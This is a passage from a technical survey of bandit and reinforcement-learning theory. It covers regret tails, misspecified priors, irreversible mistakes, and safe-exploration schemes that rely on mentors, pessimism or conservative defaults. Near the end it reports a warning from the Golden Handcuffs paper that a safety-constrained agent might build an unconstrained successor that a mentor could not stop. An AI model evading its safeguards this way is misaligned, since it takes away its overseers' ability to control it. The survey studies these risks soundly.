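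These results assume a particular family of reward distributions. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, proved upper bounds on the regret tail for an optimistic rule that needs much weaker assumptions, such as a known range of rewards. When rewards can take only finitely many values, as with star ratings, their upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

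Greed and pessimism are much riskier than KL-UCB or Thompson sampling because their chance of getting stuck on the worse arm forever doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

### What safety costs

An optimist can make disasters rarer by widening the bounds. In KL-UCB, this means replacing $\ln t$ with $(1+b)\ln t$. Fan and Glynn showed that this multiplies the tail exponent by $1+b$, and average regret by the same factor in the long run. With $b=1$, the player in the example returns to the better arm around round $5^{n/2}$. It now takes 12 failures to keep them away for 10,000 rounds, so the probability of this happening falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. The average regret given by the Lai–Robbins formula roughly doubles, from 21 to 41. No rule can avoid this increase in regret, because any rule whose probability of losing an amount proportional to $T$ falls at least as fast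 as $T^{-(1+b)}$ in every world must have average regret of at least $1+b$ times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, asked whether the probability of disaster could fall exponentially instead. They proved that it can't for any policy whose regret in every fixed world grows more slowly than every power of $T$. This rules out the standard forms of UCB and Thompson sampling. But a policy *can* combine an exponentially small risk with a worst-case average regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. With two arms, they replace the usual bonus, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, with one proportional to

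$$\frac{\sqrt{T\ln T}}{n}.$$

After 100 plays in a game of 10,000 rounds, the new bonus is ten times as wide as the old one, so the player keeps alternating between the arms for on the order of $\sqrt T$ rounds, whatever the early results. The bonus then shrinks faster than usual, so the player doesn't explore for too long. The probability of losing an amount proportional to $T$ falls like $e^{-c\sqrt T}$ for some constant $c$, the best possible rate for a policy with this worst-case regret. The drawback is extra exploration in easy problems, where ordinary UCB would have regret of order $\ln T$.

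Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) worked out the full trade-off in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*. It can be seen by comparing two worlds that differ only in arm B, which is the worse arm in the first and the better arm in the second. In the first world, a player with low regret tries B only a few times. In the second, B's early results could by chance look the same as in the first, and the player would then abandon the better arm. If the player tries B about $N$ times in the first world, the probability of being misled in the second is at least about $e^{-cN}$. When $N$ is of order $\ln T$, this bound is a power of $1/T$. For the probability to be exponentially small, $N$ has to grow like a power of $T$.

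For a rule whose average regret in a fixed world grows like $T^\beta$ over $T$ rounds, the probability of a large loss is at best about $e^{-T^\beta}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 100 million rounds, $\beta=1/4$ gives an average regret of order 100 and a probability of order $e^{-100}$. If regret is instead of order $\ln T$, about 18 here, the probability of a large loss could be around one in 100 million.

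Knowing the horizon also helps. A player who doesn't know it can reduce the probability of losing more than $x$ only to about $e^{-x^\beta}$. For a loss of 10,000 and $\beta=1/4$, that is $e^{-10}$ instead of $e^{-100}$. By the time this player has lost $x$, they may have played only about $x$ rounds and made about $x^\beta$ checks, whereas a player who knows the horizon can make all $T^\beta$ checks early.

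### Thompson sampling with two correlated arms

A correct prior doesn't remove the risk. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, study the search for the best input to an expensive experiment, with a Gaussian process as the prior over possible functions. In their simplest case there are just two inputs, or arms. Their values have normal priors with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ½, and the noise also has variance 1. The world really is drawn from this prior. They proved that under Thompson sampling

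$$\Pr\left(R(T)\ge\frac T2\right)\ge\frac{c_1}{T^{c_2}}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

The proof describes a case where both arms are far better than expected. For $T=10{,}000$, suppose arm 1 is worth about 12 and arm 2 about 13. If the player starts with arm 1 and keeps getting results near 12, the correlation raises their estimate for arm 2 to only about 6, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A draw for arm 2 would then beat arm 1 less than once in 500 billion rounds, so the player keeps choosing arm 1 and gets about 1 less per round than arm 2 would give.

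In the proof, $c_2$ is 17, so with 10,000 rounds $T^{-c_2}$ is $10^{-68}$. Takeno and Iwazaki therefore caution that the theorem does not necessarily mean Thompson sampling is unstable in practice. GP-UCB, the optimistic rule, has a bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$ and depends only logarithmically on $1/\delta$. The theorem rules out such a bound for Thompson sampling in general.

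This doesn't contradict Fan and Glynn's result about optimistic rules. As Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain for ordinary bandits, an optimistic rule gets the logarithmic guarantee by choosing $\delta$ in advance and setting the width to match, but a single fixed width doesn't give it for every $\delta$ at once. Takeno and Iwazaki took the inspiration for their theorem from an earlier proof that GP-UCB with a fixed width can also lose a great deal. They suspect that widening the posterior would give Thompson sampling a logarithmic guarantee too, but haven't proved it.

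They did improve the guarantee for the ordinary version. Earlier bounds on average regret implied that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}/\delta$, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the function. By bounding the average squared regret, Takeno and Iwazaki reduced this to

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\gamma_T\ln T}{\delta}}.$$

For a failure probability $\delta$ of 1 per cent, the factor that depends on $\delta$ falls from 100 to 10. Nobody knows whether this dependence is the best possible.

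### The cost of a wrong prior

Russo and Van Roy give a simple limit on the damage from a wrong prior. Suppose nature draws the world from $\mu$, but the player acts as if the prior were $\tilde\mu$. For a finite list of possible worlds,

$$\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,\text{Regret}(T,\theta)\le\left(\max_\theta\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\tilde\mu(\theta)}\right)\sum_\theta\tilde\mu(\theta)\,\text{Regret}(T,\theta).$$

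The left side is the player's true Bayesian regret, and the last sum is what that regret would be if the assumed prior were correct. The inequality holds because each world's true probability is at most the largest ratio times its assumed probability.

Suppose a player thinks a new arm has a 1 per cent chance of being the best, but the true chance is 10 per cent, and the assumed and true priors otherwise agree. The ratio of true to assumed probability is 10 in worlds where the new arm is best and 0.91 in the others. If the player's Bayesian regret is 5 under the assumed prior, it is at most 50 under the true one. If the player gave no probability to worlds where the new arm is best, the ratio there would be infinite, and Thompson sampling would never draw such a world, whatever the data.

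Assuming too much uncertainty is usually safer than assuming too little. If an arm's value has a normal prior with standard deviation 1 and the player assumes 2, the ratio of the true density to the assumed density is never above 2. If the player assumes ½, the ratio has no upper limit, because the assumed prior makes extreme values far too improbable. Even with the wide prior, the guarantee weakens quickly as arms are added, and for ten independent arms the limit is $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

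The actual loss is often much lower than the limit, but not always. In Zhang's trap, the player assigned a probability of only one in a million to the world in which the risky arm was better. If that world is certain to be the true one, the ratio is a million, and the player's average loss over a million rounds is hundreds of thousands of times what they expected.

### Priors meant to express ignorance

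A prior can also fail without ruling anything out. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, consider normal rewards whose mean and variance are both unknown. Several standard priors for this case are meant to favour no particular answer. Thompson sampling reaches the lowest possible long-run regret with a uniform prior, but its regret can grow like a power of $T$ with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on small variances. They prove the result for the Jeffreys prior in a case that should be easier, where the player already knows everything about the worse arm.

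Probability matching does badly when the first results from the better arm are low and very close together. Suppose that arm has a true mean of 1, the other is known to average 0.5, and the first two results from the better arm are −0.01 and 0.01. Under the Jeffreys prior, the player concludes that the better arm has very little noise and a mean near 0. Only one draw for its mean in 10,000 is then above 0.5. If the two results had been ten times closer together, only one draw in a million would have been.

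Starting results that are ten times closer together are a tenth as likely, but they make the wait 100 times as long, so the average wait over all possible starts is infinite. Under the reference prior, which gives small variances less weight, the probability falls in the same proportion as the wait grows, and Thompson sampling still misses the best long-run rate in some worlds. Under the uniform prior, the probability falls faster than the wait grows, so these starts add only a limited amount to regret.

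The Jeffreys and reference priors work well in most runs, but enormous losses in a few make the average loss high. Honda and Takemura don't conclude that these priors are bad.

### Underestimated noise

Optimistic rules don't need priors, but they still need an assumption about how noisy the rewards are. If KL-UCB is designed for normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$, Fan and Glynn showed that the tail exponent changes from 1 to $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. When the true variance is twice the assumed one, the probability of losing more than $x$ falls only like $1/\sqrt x$, and average regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ instead of $\ln T$. When it is four times the assumed one, average regret grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$. The same is true of Thompson sampling with normal priors and the same wrong variance.

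A rule that gets the variance right can still do badly if successive results from an arm are related. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second-best 70 per cent. If results are independent, the tail exponent under KL-UCB is 1.34. Suppose instead that the best arm still succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall, but 85 per cent after a success and 60 per cent after a failure. Failures then tend to come in runs, which makes an unlucky start more probable. The exponent falls to 0.76, and average regret grows at least roughly as fast as $T^{0.24}$.

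Wider bounds protect against both mistakes, within limits. With normally distributed rewards, multiplying $\ln t$ by $1+b$ keeps regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one. The much wider bonus that Simchi-Levi and colleagues proposed in 2022 keeps worst-case regret at order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, however badly the player underestimates the noise, although the constant gets worse. They also show that if the usual bonus is $\sigma\sqrt{\eta\ln T/n}$ and $\eta$ is very small, worst-case regret is at least of order $T^{1-2\eta}$, ignoring logarithms, which is $T^{0.9}$ when $\eta=0.05$.

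A pessimist working from a fixed record also needs wide enough bounds. In the earlier record with one well-tested good arm and 100 bad arms tried twice each, a pessimist with uniform priors picks a lucky bad arm if its lower bounds are less than about 0.28 standard deviations below the means.

### Approximate posteriors

Even a player with the right prior and noise level may be unable to draw from the exact posterior. Takeno and Iwazaki's analysis ignores the error from approximate draws, although draws from a Gaussian process usually have to be approximate. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019), Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke showed that a small error that doesn't shrink as the data accumulate can make regret grow in proportion to $T$.

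The approximation error can cause too little exploration or too much. If the approximation rounds a good arm's small chance of being the best down to zero, as the small ensembles discussed earlier can, the player never tries that arm. If it instead always gives a bad arm a 1 per cent chance, the player chooses that arm in 1 per cent of rounds. With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, those choices alone lose 1,000 successes over a million rounds, compared with a loss of 31 under the Lai–Robbins formula.

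Phan and colleagues found that a small amount of forced exploration can repair the first kind of error, because it produces the missing data. It can't repair the second, because the player already explores too much.

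## What if some mistakes cannot be undone?

Nearly all the regret bounds so far assume that the player can recover from a mistake, because the same arms are always available, each episode starts afresh, or the player can get from any state to any other. Many real mistakes can't be undone. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

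The simplest case is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A player has two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and doesn't know which is which. Whatever rule the player follows, there is a world in which it picks the wrong action with probability at least 1/2, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$.

### A single irreversible choice

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 1 every round. A second action is untried and irreversible. The player believes that taking it will give 1.1 every round from then on with probability 0.9, and 0 every round otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.99 a round, so the Bayes-optimal player refuses it.

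If the player could go back, one trial would be well worth making. It would lose 0.01 on average, and the player could then keep the better action and average 1.09 a round. When the choice is irreversible, the player learns the same thing from the trial but can't use it, much as in learning from a fixed record.

An optimist takes the untried action because it could yield 1.1, while a pessimist refuses it. The reward has a standard deviation of 0.33, so an optimist who ranks actions by the upper bound $m+ks$ chooses the untried one for any $k$ above about 0.03. A player using Thompson sampling takes it with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.999 within three rounds, because refusing teaches them nothing and they draw again each round.

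With 1.2 instead of 1.1, the expected reward is 1.08, so the Bayes-optimal player accepts. The pessimist still refuses unless $k$ is below about 0.22.

| Rule | Might pay 1.1 | Might pay 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | refuse | take |
| Optimism | take | take |
| Thompson sampling | take | take |
| Pessimism | refuse | refuse |

The optimist's error in the first case reduces the average reward by 0.01 a round, and the pessimist's error in the second reduces it by 0.08. But the optimist has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, while the pessimist always gets 1.

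Every player, even the Bayes-optimal one, has regret proportional to $T$ here. In the first case, refusing the action has an average regret of 0.09 a round, because the action would probably have been better, and taking it has an average regret of 0.10.

Thompson sampling can be far more reckless than this. Suppose the untried action has only a 1 per cent chance of yielding 1.1 and is otherwise ruinous. An optimist with $k=2$ gives it an upper bound of about 0.23 and refuses it. A player using Thompson sampling has a 99 per cent chance of taking it within 459 rounds.

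### Learning in any environment

In a general environment, the next observation and reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the player may never face the same situation twice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that sublinear regret is impossible in such environments because of traps. Much of the theory therefore uses a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality: the player's expected future reward should approach the best achievable *from the player's current position*.

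*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) showed that optimism can achieve this. The player starts with a finite list of deterministic worlds, one of which is the true one. They pick the world in which they could earn the most and follow the best plan for it until something happens that contradicts that world. They then cross out every world that doesn't fit what has happened so far and pick again. If nothing ever contradicts the chosen world, the player gets the reward they expected, and no other world left on the list offers more.

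Each serious mistake eventually rules out at least one world, so the number of bad rounds is limited. With 100 worlds and a discount factor of 0.99, there are at most about 46,000 rounds in which the player falls short of the best achievable value by more than 1 per cent of the maximum. If outcomes are random, the player rules out any world that makes the record much less probable than the best-fitting world does. *Rationality, optimism and guarantees in general reinforcement learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives axioms of rational choice that allow this kind of optimism.

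*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, such as all computable ones. The method is PSRL without fixed episodes. The player keeps each drawn world long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. The true world's posterior probability never falls to zero, so the player keeps drawing it and gathering evidence about its best policy. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall tends to zero, but gave no rate.

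They also proved that regret is sublinear if mistakes are recoverable. Mistakes are recoverable if a player who did as badly as possible until round $t$, and then switched to the best policy, would do almost as well from then on as someone who had followed the best policy throughout, with the gap vanishing as $t$ grows. The irreversible action does not meet this condition.

Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality is a very weak guarantee. A player stuck with a reward of 0 forever is behaving optimally, because every action is equally bad. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an asymptotically optimal player has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure".

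### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of that remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One of them had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. A player guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable world has to find out whether such unlikely possibilities are true.

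Suppose a player has pressed a red button 1,000 times and then stops for good. A second world could be identical to the real one except that the next press brings the highest possible reward for ever. Because the player never presses again, their record will always fit both worlds equally well. In the second world, they would always fall short of the best achievable value, which contradicts the guarantee, so the player can't have stopped for good. The same argument applies to any computable plan, of any fixed length, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

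Some of those plans could destroy the player. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the player has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the attempts continue. The player can avoid this only by reaching a position where it can no longer be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself has lost much of its power to act.

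The theorem assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because otherwise the player might have nothing left to look for. But the known asymptotically optimal methods, including Thompson sampling, try everything even without this assumption.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two grades of the guarantee. A player is weakly optimal if their average shortfall over time goes to zero, and strongly optimal if the shortfall itself goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gave the first strongly optimal method for all computable probabilistic worlds. A player using this method explores more when they expect to learn more. The destruction theorem applies to both grades, in a slightly weaker form for weak optimality. It doesn't apply to Sunehag and Hutter's optimist, who considers only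 a limited list of worlds, though that optimist would still take the irreversible action in the example.

The Bayes-optimal player can avoid this fate by giving up on exploration. Suppose one action gives a reward of ½, and another gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 after that. The second action has a 50 per cent chance of never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth trying in the first round. But if the player tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the player is 99 per cent certain that it will never give a reward, and another attempt isn't worth losing the ½. The player may miss the larger reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the alternative.

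### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took Sunehag and Hutter's optimist and replaced the best case with the worst. The player ranks the possible worlds by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The player then follows the policy

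$$\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward from policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. This is maximin expected utility, with a set of worlds that changes as the evidence does.

In the example, the good world has probability 0.9. With $\beta=0.95$, that is less than $\beta$, so the set also includes the bad world and the player refuses the untried action. With $\beta=0.85$, the set contains only the good world, so the player ignores the 10 per cent chance of ruin and takes the action, even when it might yield only 1.1.

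No value of $\beta$ gives the right answer for both 1.1 and 1.2. The player refuses both gambles if $\beta$ is 0.9 or above and accepts both otherwise. The set depends on how probable the worlds are, not on how much the player could gain or lose in them.

A player this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor and use Thompson sampling to decide when to ask. In each round, the player draws one world from the posterior and one guess at the mentor's policy from a separate posterior. If that policy's value in that world exceeds the player's own worst-case value by at least a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

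Suppose $\beta=0.95$, the possible payoff is 1.1, rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. A player sure that the mentor would take the untried action would ask in about 4 per cent of rounds. An optimistic draw here only makes the player ask the mentor, who may know more about the action than the player does.

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results:

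- In the long run, the player does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.
- The probability of asking tends to zero.
- For any event $E$ that a computer can check for quickly enough, the probability that the player is ever the first to cause it is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w)$, where $w$ is the true world's prior probability and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

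The third result uses a doomsday copy of the true world. The copy is identical until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then no evidence can distinguish the two, so the copy's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true world's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy always stays in $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the player does something else or asks the mentor, even if nobody has specified in advance that $E$ is bad.

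$\beta$ may have to be very close to 1. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires $\beta=0.9999999$. At $\beta=0.95$ the bound on the risk is 5,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true world becomes much more probable before the player takes over.

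The theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both on the player's lists, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They give no convergence rates, and the calculations are intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple. The first result has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it can hold even when the player and mentor are both in a trap, where they do equally well. The protection against traps comes from the third result and the mentor's good sense.

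A pessimistic player can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives ½, the player eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) simplifies the approach by removing both the worst-case set and the Thompson-sampled questions. The player maximises ordinary expected reward, but their prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the player can gain little by trying something new and, as far as they know, could lose a great deal.

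This makes caution depend on the stakes. Suppose the bad outcome in the example were −10 a round instead of 0. The player would accept a possible 1.1 only if the chance of −10 were below 0.9 per cent, and a possible 1.2 only if it were below 1.8 per cent.

A mentor takes over whenever the player's predicted value falls to −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random, for stretches that become longer and less frequent. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the player then falls noticeably short of the best mentor in at most about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ rounds, again judged from the player's current position. Cohen and Hutter's result did not include such a rate.

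The share of rounds given to mentors tends to zero, but slowly. With the settings in the theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70 per cent of the actions after a million rounds, and about 4 per cent after a trillion.

The safety theorem holds with certainty, not just with high probability. If the shortest program that recognises an event has $K$ bits, and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for some constant $C$, the player never causes the event before a mentor has. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, and the bound on how often the player hands over to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$. The player's prior covers every computable world, so no computer can run the method exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the player might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop it.

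### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another line of work avoids Bayesian calculations altogether. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The player tries to maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t,$$

which is the probability of getting through the whole game. A player who is safe with probability 0.999 in every round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the player's, and the aim is for this total to tend to zero as the horizon grows. An average that tends to zero would not be enough.

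They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor recommended an action in one situation, using it in another lowers the chance of staying safe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, where $L$ is now a constant.

That isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, that range is split into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The mentor knows the safe action and always takes it. Over a million rounds with 1,000 questions, the player learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. With $L=1$, a wrong guess adds only 0.0025 percentage points of risk on average, but the player makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily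 complicated, any player whose rate of questions tends to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1.

The problem becomes manageable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. The player follows a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks questions at random to train it. The player also asks whenever the proposed action has no precedent in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the extra questions limit the harm from each mistake. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, regret falls like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms.

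In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to MDPs in which the player also wants reward and can never start again. They compare the player's total reward with what the mentor would have earned starting from the same state, so one mistake that traps the player can lose reward in every later round, up to $T$ in total. Regret therefore stays sublinear only if total irreversible damage tends to zero, which the 2024 method achieves.

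The resulting regret and number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. With $n=1$ and a million rounds, that is about 3 per cent of rounds, ignoring constants. With $n=10$ it is 53 per cent, and still 28 per cent after a trillion rounds. The player also has to measure the similarity between situations without error, and reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the method is not ready for practical use.

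Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for a smaller setting, with finitely many states and possible worlds. The adviser never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one. As Plaut and colleagues describe the result, the player's average regret tends to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, even relative to the best policy, not just the adviser. The player takes an action in a state only after seeing the adviser take it there. This method can't work when no state repeats. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states.

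In the irreversible example, a mentor who knows the answer helps the player as much as being able to go back. The player asks one question and takes the action only if it yields 1.1, for an average of 1.09 a round.

### Conservative bandits

A player without a mentor may still have a safe default, such as the product a company already sells. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Yifan Wu and colleagues require the player's total reward to stay above a fixed share of what the default would have earned at every point in the game. The player finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, then adds the lower bound on its reward to the lower bound on their earnings so far. If this sum is below the required level, they play the default arm instead.

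Suppose the default is known to earn 0.5 a round and the player may lose at most 10 per cent of that. Nine rounds of the default earn 4.5, which is exactly the minimum for ten rounds, so the player can try a new arm once even if it earns nothing. They can explore about one round in ten until the new arm's lower bound rises above zero, and then more often. The player uses optimism to choose which arm to try and pessimism to limit how often they explore.

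This works because a bad trial loses at most one round's reward. In the irreversible example, a player could build up a reserve by taking the known action for 1,000 rounds. If the untried action then gave no reward, the player's total would stay at 1,000, and by round 1,112 it would be below 90 per cent of the default's total. No reserve can cover a permanent loss, so a veto that accounted for enough future rounds would always block the untried action.

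### Paralysis and the limits of mentors

Too much pessimism can leave a player unable to choose sensibly. This is partly because even the known action can end in ruin if the player counts every conceivable disaster, however improbable. The worst case then gives no reason to prefer that action. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that maximising the worst possible return did more harm than good in experiments. Gaskett proposed a milder version, in which the player assumes that each future action has some probability of being the worst one available.

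Cohen and Hutter's $\beta$ and Ebtekar and Cohen's $L$ can both be set to less extreme values, but neither parameter separates good surprises from bad ones. A player who never causes anything unprecedented also misses unprecedented successes. Ebtekar and Cohen note that if a task needs better performance than any mentor can achieve, the same guarantee can stop the player from achieving it. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if those mentors can be shown to be safe, and say that only experiments can show whether any setting of $L$ is both safe and useful.

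The guarantees therefore depend heavily on the mentor. If the mentor refuses a gamble worth 1.08 a round, a pessimist will keep refusing it. If the mentor takes a ruinous gamble, that doesn't count as the player's mistake under the theorems.

However, the mentor can avoid carrying out a harmful plan without recognising the danger, whereas a supervisor with a veto has to spot the danger when someone else proposes the plan. Cohen and colleagues argue that people often avoid very dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. This is less reassuring when the mentor takes over partway through, in a situation that the player's earlier choices created and that the mentor would never have got into alone.
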